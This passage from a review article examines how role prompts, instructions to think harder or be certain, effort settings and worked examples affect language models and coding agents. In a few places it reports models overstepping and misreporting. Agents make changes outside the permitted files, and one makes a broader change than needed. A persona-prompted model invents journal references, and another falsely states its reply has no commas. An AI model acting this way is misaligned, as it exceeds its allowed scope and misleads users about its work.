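The two R1-Distill models are reasoning-distilled: they learned by imitating the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues report that roles help such models, but the evidence comes only from MT-Bench. Scores for reasoning, coding and science rose with every role, including irrelevant ones, and a matching expert role did no better than a random one. The researchers conclude that any long, structured text triggers the reasoning these models learned in training. If so, the benefit comes from the extra text and has little to do with expertise.

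Even on MT-Bench the results were mixed. With matched expert roles, the average score rose from 6.51 to 6.73 for the distilled Llama model and fell from 6.78 to 6.73 for the distilled Qwen model. Both models lost accuracy on MMLU, the Qwen model by 18 points. But the MMLU test required them to choose a letter immediately, without reasoning first, so its results are weak evidence of how a role affects a reasoning model in normal use.

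### What a role changes inside the model

Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how a role affects a model's internal calculations in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers gave three small models MMLU questions and changed one word in the role, such as "good student" to "bad student". In the main model, Llama 3.2 1B, negative descriptions lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones.

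They then selected questions that the model answered correctly with one role and incorrectly with another. During the incorrect run, they replaced the activations of one component with those from the correct run and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer. Early layers processed the meaning of the role word, which then influenced the answer through attention components in the middle layers. These components pass information between tokens. However, the role's average effect in this experiment was tiny.

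*As X, Do Y* (2026) reports that the role and the task contribute roughly additively to the model's activations where the prompt ends and the answer begins. Changing the activations there could not reproduce the full effect of a role, because the model also kept using the role text itself. This may help explain how one sentence can affect the style of a whole answer.

Some evidence suggests that models contain expertise that a role could bring out. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes an experiment that extracted patterns of activation for professions such as chemist and doctor. Strengthening these patterns improved performance on tasks in the matching field. But the experiment changed the activations directly, and writing "You are a chemist" may not change them in the same way or by the same amount.

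None of this work tests whether instruction-following competes with recall. A direct test would block a role's effect on instruction-following inside the model and check whether factual accuracy recovered.

### Depth and clarity in open-ended answers

Many people use a role because they want advice or an explanation, for which there may be no single right answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 such questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each one without a role, with a generic expert role and with more detailed roles selected from a library of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a model judge, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows four of these and the overall average:

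| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role chosen by text similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Detailed role chosen by similarity and a language model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

Roles made answers deeper but less clear, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Better role selection helped a little but did not remove the trade-off. The detailed roles were designed to encourage professional terminology, so some loss of clarity is unsurprising. Answers with detailed roles were also longer, and the judge may have mistaken length for depth. However, a general preference for longer answers cannot explain the drop in clarity.

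The effect of a role also depended on the type of question, with a small gain on advice and a much larger loss on explanations. On the 850 questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, the best role-selection method averaged 4.40, compared with 4.38 without a role. On the 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, it averaged 4.32, compared with 4.44 without a role. Prompts with a role scored best in medicine and psychology, and prompts without one scored best in the other four fields.

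### Broken constraints and claims of fabrication

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models on requests in which real users had assigned a role. They made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without. They gave both versions one to three requirements that a program could check, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a given phrase. A response passed only if it met every requirement. They also extended each request into a simulated conversation of up to five turns, and a language model scored other qualities from 1 to 5.

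| Model | Met all requirements without a role (%) | Met all requirements with a role (%) | Change in expert depth | Change in avoiding unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9 | 52.4 | +0.99 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3 | 53.4 | +0.92 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.3 | 53.2 | +0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 84.5 | 55.6 | +0.96 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
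| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | +0.53 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | +0.05 | −0.04 |

All eight models became 17 to 30 points worse at meeting the requirements. One user asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) to find mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. When given the role of "analyst", it added an introduction and usage notes that contained four commas, while stating that the pattern itself had none.

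Roles mostly reduced compliance with requirements that apply throughout a response, such as length limits and forbidden words, and also with fixed endings. They had less effect on titles and section labels. The cause is still unclear. The analyst example suggests that extra explanation causes the failures, but adjusting for response length barely changed the estimated effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 17 points even though its answers gained no depth. The result needs replication because it is far larger than most effects of short roles on factual accuracy.

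This result also complicates Hu and colleagues' account. If roles strengthened instruction-following in general, they should help a model obey a ban on commas. The MT-Bench judge rewarded answers that looked appropriate, such as a professional email with a subject line, while Ji and colleagues used a program to check explicit requirements. A role may make an answer look more professional and still lead the model to break a rule the user stated.

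The gain in depth was significant in six of the eight models. One pair of prompts asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" changed a generic answer into one that dealt with the small number of sepsis cases in the data and warned that large amounts of fluid could be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. In the Qwen models, much of the gain was associated with longer answers, since the average fell from 0.97 to 0.46 when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. When other models rescored a sample of Qwen answers, the gain was 0.28 using GPT-5.4's scores and only 0.05 using Claude Opus 4.8's.

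The paper's claim that roles increase fabrication has weaker support. The judge looked for specific details, such as statistics, citations and names, that had no support in the conversation, but did not check whether they were true. Scores changed by between −0.12 and +0.05 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5.4 improved significantly, and two of the Qwen models showed no significant change. The average decline among Qwen answers disappeared after adjustment for length.

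A second test gives the claim more support. When the judge compared the two answers directly on this quality, it favoured the version with a role in only 22% to 36% of comparisons across the six models with results. A role may lead some models to write longer answers with a few more unsupported details. Individual cases can be much worse. One model refused to write a medical case study that called for images it did not have, but when given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote one and invented journal references. Invented references are a problem for the user whether the role itself or the extra length causes them.

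### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different things. A short role has little effect on whether a model knows a fact, but it can change the vocabulary, length and emphasis of an answer. Studies that use an answer key therefore tend to find little benefit, while studies that use a judge can find large changes. Results with an answer key also depend on whether the scoring program reads a written answer correctly, picks out its first capital letter or compares the probabilities of the options.

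The roles also differ. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mostly used one sentence, while Hu and colleagues' longest roles were full paragraphs that included advice on how to work. "You double-check every calculation" both describes a role and tells the model to check its work, so a test of the whole paragraph cannot show which part mattered. Hu and colleagues found that moving a role between the system prompt and the user's message made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral but mattered more for Llama. Khan and colleagues recommend placing the role before the question, although their scoring makes that comparison hard to trust.

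Model size does not consistently predict how a role affects a model's answers. Zheng and colleagues found that sensitivity to roles did not depend on size, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from roles tailored to each question. Newer models can also differ sharply from one another, as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in their depth scores. The factual tests described here used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how a role affects the accuracy of the strongest current reasoning models.

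### When to use a role

A role is useful when the user wants a particular voice or point of view. For example, a training exercise may need the model to play a difficult customer, or a company may want its assistant to have a consistent manner. Here the role defines the task, and the user can judge directly whether the answer fits it. A role can also be a short way to ask for professional caution, as in Xiao and colleagues' medical questions, though the average benefit there was small.

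It is usually safer to state a specific request than to imply it with a role. "Review this code for security flaws" specifies what to look for, whereas "You are a security engineer" leaves the model to infer the task and may also introduce an unwanted professional style. If the role is meant to set the level of an explanation, the prompt can describe the reader instead. Zheng and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy when the prompt named the audience than when it assigned the model a role.

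A product can use a role only for the requests that need one. Hu and colleagues' PRISM method adds a small component that switches on role-like behaviour for some prompts and not others. In Qwen2.5-7B, it switched this behaviour on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 60.3% to 63.7%. Putting a matched expert role in every prompt raised refusals further, to 67.3%, but lowered MMLU accuracy to 69.0%. Developers can get a similar benefit more simply by leaving the role out of requests for facts or calculations. If another program will read the output, they should also check the format automatically, because a role may make the model more likely to break it.

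## Instructions to take more time, think harder or be certain

A language model can spend longer on a problem only by writing more tokens before it answers. An instruction to take more time or think harder therefore helps if it leads the model to write useful steps that it would otherwise have skipped. "Let's think step by step" had this effect on the model that Kojima and colleagues tested, but a model that writes out its working unprompted already gets most of that benefit.

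### Where written steps help

Even compared with answering immediately, writing out steps helps more on some tasks than on others. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Each compared a prompt that led a model to write a chain of thought with one that led it to answer directly. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On the other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

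The researchers found the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. They divided the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The group with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, and a question's group depends partly on whether the model's response includes an equation, but the result fits the rest of their evidence.

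To find out why writing out steps helps, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from calculation. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and compared three ways of getting an answer from it. The model could answer immediately, work through the plan in writing, or pass the plan to ordinary software that ran it. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and running it in software worked best in most cases.

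Written steps seem to help mainly by giving the model a place to keep intermediate results, such as the 29 books in the library-cart problem. In one CommonsenseQA question, the model must say where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. It only has to connect the description with a waterfall, so it has no intermediate results to keep.

These gains overstate what "think step by step" adds to a plain prompt. Sprague and colleagues compared that instruction with prompts that told the model to answer immediately, whereas a plain prompt lets the model write out steps first. They noted that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems. For such models, the comparison mostly measures how much accuracy falls when a prompt stops them from writing out steps.

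### Tasks on which reasoning lowered accuracy

People sometimes do worse at a task when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this finding to look for tasks on which reasoning might also make models do worse. They expected this on tasks where language caused the difficulty for people, because a chain of thought is also made of language.

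One task used strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules about which letters can follow which. The model saw 15 examples and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. In another task, it had to pick out a person it had just seen from five pictures of people who fitted the same verbal description. In the third, it had to learn labels for ten vehicles by guessing, getting feedback and trying again.

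| Task | Measure | GPT-4o: direct answer → with reasoning | Claude 3 Opus: direct answer → with reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: direct answer → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Accuracy (%) | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Matching faces | Accuracy (%) | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Labelling vehicles | Passes through the list before all labels were right | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

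The vehicle task shows most clearly what goes wrong. One feature of the vehicles predicted the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique colour. A model could therefore get every label right by matching each colour to its label, which the feedback in its prompt had already given. With reasoning, GPT-4o stayed at about eight correct labels out of ten, the score that the 80% feature alone would give. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning led it to look for a general rule and neglect the answers in its prompt.

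On the grammar task, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, while OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, a gap of 36.3 points. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap, because these are different models. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points when it reasoned first is better evidence that reasoning can lower accuracy.

Reasoning did not harm models as consistently on three other tasks that people do worse on after deliberating. When models judged whether two statements contradicted each other, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. Reasoning also helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, which involves adding up many small considerations. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Liu and colleagues describe the effects on these three tasks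 as mixed.

Later studies report similar exceptions for reasoning models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares the same models with and without reasoning on tasks involving individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at the palindrome test and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks that it already did nearly perfectly. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant but led to worse results on some trick questions about wording and physics. Its explanation is that the model sometimes started with the right answer and abandoned it after further reasoning.

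*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers questions about what other people know or believe. Longer reasoning was associated with more failures, but hard questions can cause both. Limiting reasoning tokens reduced the failures, so the length itself probably caused some of them.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work showing that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. If so, an instruction to think longer that helped one model could push its successor past the peak. But these studies mostly varied or measured the amount of reasoning and did not test the effect of asking for more of it in a prompt.

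### A test of effort instructions on coding agents

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested how the wording of these instructions affects coding agents. These are models that work on software by repeatedly reading files, editing them and running tests. An instruction can change what such an agent does as well as how much it writes. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, measures and thresholds before looking at any results.

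The researchers wrote 24 small programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go. The agent could run one set of tests, and its success was judged partly on a second, hidden set. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, in two harnesses, Claude Code and the simpler PI.DEV. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its system prompt and tools and decides when to call it again. There were 4,644 valid runs, including follow-up replications.

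The plain prompts were precise. One asked the agent to fix a function that returned the amount of a discount instead of the discounted price. It named the file the agent could change and the command for running the tests, and told the agent to stop when the tests passed. The main variants added an instruction to the plain prompt. The table shows how many reasoning tokens (the tokens in a model's chain of thought) the open-weight models produced with each variant, relative to the plain prompt.

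| Added instruction, in brief | Reasoning tokens (plain prompt = 1) |
|---|---|
| Think very deeply, consider every possibility and verify each step repeatedly | 1.6–2.2 |
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4–7.4 |
| Be absolutely confident, and re-verify until nothing can be wrong | 1.3–1.9 |
| The same requirements again in other words | about 1.0 |
| Work efficiently, make the smallest sufficient change and stop when the criteria pass | 0.5–1.2 |

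To guard against the winner's curse, Weinberger and Hozez used 16 tasks to find the three most wasteful instructions for each model, then tested those instructions on eight held-out tasks. Asking for several approaches increased reasoning in all six open-weight models. Asking for deep thought increased it in all five where it was among the three selected instructions.

The added length did not cause the increase. Restating the requirements had almost no effect, and neither did a long, irrelevant paragraph about the company's internal debates, but one short sentence with a wrong guess about the bug's location multiplied reasoning by 2.6. In a separate experiment with three of the models, four paraphrases of each instruction all increased reasoning, while neutral text of the same length left it between 0.96 and 1.05 times the plain level. Most studies of role instructions lack this kind of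 control. The size of the effect did depend on the wording. A concise request for several approaches tripled reasoning, and a wordy one multiplied it by 6.7.

Claude Sonnet 5 responded differently to some of the instructions. Its provider does not report reasoning tokens separately, so the researchers counted all its output. Asking for several approaches multiplied output by 2.5 to 2.7, but asking the model to think deeply added only 25% to 30%. Weinberger and Hozez suggest that the request to think deeply has little effect because this model adjusts its own reasoning. Asking for certainty had a larger effect in Claude Code, where output rose about fourfold, though the 95% interval ran from 1.4 to 8.6.

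Ratios can also exaggerate the waste. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, added in a follow-up, reasoned 16.6 times as much when asked for several approaches. But it used a median of only 55 reasoning tokens with the plain prompt, far fewer than the earlier Kimi models, and even with the instruction it used fewer than they did.

### Did asking for several approaches help?

Because the request for several approaches caused the largest increase, Weinberger and Hozez checked whether it also produced better code, and they found no credible gain. Agents succeeded in 96.5% of runs with the plain prompt and 95.2% with the request. When Weinberger and Hozez matched runs by model, task and harness, the plain prompt did better in 26 groups and the request in 13. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time if neither was better.

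On easy tasks, success fell from 98.8% to 96.4%, and agents made changes outside the permitted files more than twice as often. Extra approaches can be harmful when the obvious fix is right, because each one gives the agent another chance to do something the user did not ask for.

The request made little difference on difficult tasks when the researchers identified the difficult combinations of task and model from one set of runs and measured success in another. In the second set, the plain prompt succeeded 98.3% of the time and the request added 0.4 points. The gain had first appeared larger, from 80.5% to 85.3%, when the researchers used the same runs for both steps. They had classed a combination as difficult if the plain prompt succeeded less than 90% of the time. Some combinations fell below 90% only by chance, so any second attempt at them would tend to look better.

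The researchers also read the cases in which the request appeared to turn a failure into a success. In several of them, the agent with the plain prompt had written fewer than 40 reasoning tokens before giving up. They found no case in which an approach the agent considered and rejected contained a solution that a run with the plain prompt had looked for and missed.

### What the extra reasoning contained

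Weinberger and Hozez used a model judge to classify the contents of 2,801 reasoning traces, the records of what an open-weight model wrote while working. They did not show the judge which instruction the agent had received, and they required it to quote evidence for everything it counted.

Agents that were asked for several approaches considered about 3.5 more per run. They worked out about three in some detail and then dropped them. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sketched a design using a ready-made data structure, noted that it was "a bit awkward for counters", listed its drawbacks and moved on. The number of code edits did not change, so nearly all of the extra work was in the reasoning text.

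Models told to think very deeply wrote 2.2 times as much but did not form more hypotheses or gather much more evidence. The judge also found no typical increase in useful checking, although the instruction asked for repeated verification. The text became more repetitive, which the researchers confirmed by measuring how well it compressed.

Asking for certainty typically led the agents to re-establish one more fact that they had already settled and to make one to three more tool calls after the visible tests had passed. In the most extreme case, Kimi K2.6 reran a passing test suite six times. The code had not changed, so the reruns could provide almost no new information.

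The counts are inexact. The judge's count differed from the researchers' by at most one on 84.9% of the items, but many of the true counts are only zero or one. Agreement between different judge models was poor overall, though moderate on discarded approaches and repeated checks. The visible reasoning may also leave out part of the computation that produced the answer. The evidence that deep thought added no new hypotheses is therefore weaker than the evidence for the measured increase in tokens.

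### The cost of each success

A longer run is worth paying for if it makes success sufficiently more likely. One way to compare two prompts is the cost per success:

cost per success = average cost of a run / success rate

Suppose a run with the plain prompt costs 1 unit and succeeds 96.5% of the time. Each success costs 1.0 / 0.965, or about 1.04 units. If a run that explores several approaches costs 1.9 units and succeeds 95.2% of the time, each success costs 1.9 / 0.952, or about 2.00 units. That is 93% more per success, almost entirely because each run costs 90% more.

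This calculation is only illustrative, because the 1.9 comes from an observational comparison. Weinberger and Hozez compared 354 runs with one discarded approach to 1,934 with none. They assigned the prompts, but not whether an agent would discard an approach. A difficult task or a talkative model could lead to both a discarded approach and a higher cost. The 1.9 also compares median costs, whereas the formula uses averages. The 95.2% comes from all runs with the request.

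Runs with the most redundant checking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none. This is the largest number reported, and the same caution applies to it even more, because an agent that got stuck for some other reason would also tend to repeat its checks.

The arithmetic shows why extra effort is hard to justify on easy tasks. Even if the more expensive prompt succeeded every time, it would cost 1.9 units per success. On a task where the plain prompt succeeds 40% of the time, the more expensive prompt would break even at a 76% success rate, which is possible. The formula counts only the price of the run as the cost of a failure. A developer who might release an undetected bug could reasonably pay far more for a small gain in reliability, but here the extra spending brought no measurable gain.

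### Limits of the coding study

Success rates were near the maximum, so the study could detect only differences of about 2.8 points or more. The tasks involved fewer than four files, and the choice of design almost never determined whether the program worked. Comparing approaches is most likely to help when that choice is decisive. The results don't show that comparing approaches is a waste of time when planning a large system.

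The plain prompt also told the agent exactly what to change, how to test it and when to stop, whereas many real requests are vaguer. Some of the repeated checking may come from the conflict between an order to keep re-verifying and an order to stop when the tests pass.

The effects also varied between harnesses. In matched comparisons, instructions to explore the whole repository multiplied the amount of reasoning by 4 to 4.8 in Claude Code and by 1.1 to 2.4 in PI.DEV, so a figure measured in one product may not hold in another.

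Both researchers work for PointFive, which has a commercial interest in computing costs and could benefit from a finding that common prompts waste money. However, they published their code, prompts and data, and reported some results that favour spending more, including one on harder tasks. This makes the study easier to trust, though an outside replication on larger projects would still be valuable.

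### When a prompt tells the agent to stop early

On the well-specified tasks, the efficiency instruction, which told the agent to do as little as possible, did not reduce success. It roughly halved GLM-5.2's reasoning but made little difference to the other models, possibly because the plain prompt already told the agent to stop when the tests passed.

The same kind of instruction led to failures on a task with an ambiguous specification, where the details the agent needed were in a requirements file elsewhere in the repository. Claude Sonnet 5 failed the hidden tests in 3 of 5 runs with the efficiency instruction and in none of 5 with the plain prompt. In the failed runs, the visible tests passed and the agent stopped without opening the requirements file.

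With only five runs per prompt, all three failures would occur under the same prompt about one time in six even if the instruction had no effect. But the traces show how the failure happened, and it follows naturally from the instruction's wording. The instruction was to look at more files only when evidence required it, and passing tests gave the agent no sign that anything was missing. Weinberger and Hozez recommend keeping an explicit instruction to check the repository when the specification is incomplete.

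Their advice about certainty is similar. A user can replace a request to be "certain beyond any doubt" with an instruction to run the relevant tests after the last edit, and to rerun them only if a test fails or the code changes. This gives the agent a definite point at which to stop, which the request for certainty does not.

### Effort settings on easy and hard tasks

Extra reasoning can also be wasteful when it comes from an effort setting rather than the prompt. On eight further small tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded every time at low effort. Maximum effort multiplied the cost per success by 1.5 to 2.8.

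Weinberger and Hozez wanted tasks with room for improvement, so they picked 25 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. They chose problems whose known solutions changed at least two files and 40 lines, without looking at how any model had done on them. Each model worked on every problem in Claude Code at low, high and extra-high effort.

| Model | Effort | Problems solved out of 25 | Cost per solved problem |
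|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Low | 12 | $1.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | High | 19 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extra high | 17 | $3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | 17 | $0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 18 | $1.89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extra high | 16 | $3.62 |

At high effort, Sonnet 5 solved every problem it had solved at low effort and seven more (p = 0.016). By these figures, each additional solution cost about $3.30, which many companies would pay. Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the higher setting. At low effort, it solved nearly as many problems as Sonnet 5 did at high effort, for about a third of the cost per solution, so switching to Opus 5 was a better use of money than having Sonnet 5 reason more.

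The evidence for Sonnet 5 is promising but not firm. In the comparison the researchers had chosen in advance as their main one, between low and extra-high effort, results improved on six problems and got worse on one (p = 0.125). When they reran the ten problems whose outcome had depended on the setting, Sonnet 5 solved six at both settings, so some of the seven-problem gain was probably luck.

Too much effort also caused failures. All six runs that timed out and all four that produced no changes were at high or extra-high effort. In one case, Opus 5 at extra-high effort made a broader change than the problem needed and broke tests that had passed before.

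The researchers tested instructions to think very deeply on easy tasks, where the effort setting did not help either, and they never gave an agent such an instruction for the SWE-bench problems. The study therefore does not show that the setting works better than the instructions, since task difficulty may explain most of the contrast. The setting still has a practical advantage, because a developer can change it without adding text that the model might take as a request for more approaches or more tests. However, on the service that ran the open-weight models, changing the setting did not reliably change how much they reasoned.

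The default reasoning effort can matter more than anything the user writes. Weinberger and Hozez tested a configuration of DeepSeek's harness that used aggressive reasoning on every ordinary request. A program that adjusted the effort to the task cut the average cost of a Sonnet 5 run from 28 cents to 7 cents. The agent succeeded in all 15 runs either way, so the default was higher than these tasks needed.

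### Anthropic's lower default

A default can also be too low. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results, with much shorter waits on most tasks.

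Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. When the report came out later that month, the default was extra high for Opus 4.7 and high for the other models.

Two other problems make it hard to tell how much the effort setting contributed to the complaints. From March 26, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. In mid-April, a new system-prompt line about verbosity made things worse. Still, the company's own tests had shown a small loss before any of this, and users with difficult work were likely to notice it most.

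Anthropic concludes that, as a general rule, "the longer the model thinks, the better the output". It was describing average performance across its users' coding work, which includes many difficult tasks. Studies in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy do not necessarily contradict this, because they include tasks that need little reasoning or that reasoning disrupts. Opus 5's results on the SWE-bench problems show that the rule has exceptions in coding too.

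### What developers now recommend

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which also covers GPT-5.6, directs developers who want more reasoning to settings. In "pro mode", GPT-5.6 does more work before giving a single answer, and developers do not need to ask it to "think harder" or to produce several candidate answers. For GPT-5.6's ordinary effort setting, the guide suggests medium as a starting point and low when speed matters. It recommends high or extra high only when tests show a gain, and maximum for the hardest work where quality comes first. It advises developers moving from an older model to try their current setting and one level lower.

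In the newer GPT-6 models, a program can also change the effort during a conversation, raising it for difficult parts and lowering it for routine follow-up questions. A sentence such as "take your time" in a system prompt applies to every request, including those that need little thought.

Anthropic's guide also relies on the effort setting. It recommends deleting old instructions for the model to verify its answers, which agrees with what Weinberger and Hozez observed when they asked agents to be certain.

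Prompts written for older models can also prescribe too much of the method. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, they often spell out the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 the same instructions can add noise or make answers mechanical. In its guide for the older o-series models, OpenAI warned against "think step by step" but advised developers to describe the end goal precisely and encourage the model to continue until it met the criteria for success.

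OpenAI's suggestions for GPT-6 make the same distinction. GPT-6 Astra sometimes stops to ask a question when the user expected it to carry on, so OpenAI offers text telling it to persist until the task is complete. The model also tends to test small changes more than necessary, so the suggested text tells it to complete the required checks and repeat them only if something changes, a test fails or a concern remains. Both instructions tell the model how much work to do and give it a condition it can check.

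Asking a model to reason still makes sense when its built-in reasoning is off. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports that GPT-5.1 has a mode with no reasoning tokens, in which it behaves more like earlier models. OpenAI says prompts can still make it reason more carefully in that mode, for example by telling it to plan before each use of a tool. GPT-5.1 is then much like the model Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022, which had no built-in reasoning.

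## Worked examples

A worked example can show a model the task, a method and the form of the answer, as the baker and bus problems do. Some also contain useful facts. If a company's prompt includes three past replies to customers who wanted refunds, a model may be able to work out the company's refund policy from them.

Current models can usually infer the task and the format from a plain prompt, so an example is most likely to help when it contains a fact, convention or method the model lacks.

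### Examples with random labels

An early experiment suggested that models learn surprisingly little from examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in classification and multiple-choice examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy. In a prompt for sorting film reviews, for instance, a hostile review might be labelled "positive".

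Other features of the examples mattered more, such as the set of possible labels, the kind of text and the layout. When the model was not given the possible labels, examples with random English words as labels worked significantly better than examples with no labels. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to identify what the task looked like, and then relied on their training.

In a classification task, a random label still belongs to the right set, and a model that can recognise a hostile review can ignore the wrong label beside it. The content of examples matters more when they are worked solutions. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, eight arithmetic examples with reasoning raised accuracy far more than eight without.

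Models can also learn a wrong rule from correct examples. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) describes a small model whose prompt included 16 examples, all built from one sentence template. Most test questions used other templates that reversed the spatial logic. The model still applied the pattern from the examples, and its accuracy fell from 7.35% to 3.75%. In simpler experiments, similar prompts helped because the model stopped repeating words from the question and gave the single lower-case word the task required.

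### A scoring error on GSM8K

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that Min and colleagues studied only classification. Cheng's team instead tested instruction-tuned models on mathematics, using all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. The models were Mistral's Ministral-8B and several from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families.

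Every prompt, with or without examples, included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box using mathematical markup. The comparison with zero-shot prompts therefore measures what examples add to these instructions.

The examples at first appeared to help on GSM8K, but they could raise a model's score without improving its arithmetic. Two widely used evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, take the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, a model often boxed the right answer and then mentioned another number. In a problem about walking speed, for instance, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, and the program recorded 12. The sample solutions all ended with "So the answer is" and the boxed number, so a model that copied this ending was more likely to finish on its answer.

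Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation by blanking out parts of the examples while still using the faulty scoring. They replaced the sample questions with "xxx", then the solutions as well, and finally the closing phrase. Accuracy fell at each stage. Examples with only the closing phrase left still raised accuracy above the zero-shot level, but it returned to that level when the phrase was replaced too.

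When the researchers changed the program to read the number in the box, zero-shot accuracy rose above every few-shot result. But this first comparison put the few-shot prompts at a disadvantage because the researchers had corrected only the zero-shot score. Their later experiments corrected both scores.

### What examples added after the correction

The researchers then tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data, including picking them at random and picking the problems with the most complex solutions. For most combinations of model and benchmark, few-shot accuracy was about the same as zero-shot accuracy or lower. Varying the number of examples did not change this result. The best few-shot results on GSM8K were about 0.2 points above zero-shot, a difference of roughly three problems. On MATH, nearly every method of choosing examples did worse than using none.

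Even when average accuracy hardly changed, the examples affected individual answers. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B solved 92 problems only with examples and 91 only without them, for a net gain of one. A paired comparison gives a 95% interval of about −2 to +2 percentage points for the change in accuracy, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

The standard examples might have been too simple for these models, so Cheng and colleagues also tried solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same family as those tested, as examples. These usually worked better than the standard examples. A few combinations beat zero-shot prompting, such as Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six of the Qwen2.5-Max solutions, but most brought little or no improvement over it.

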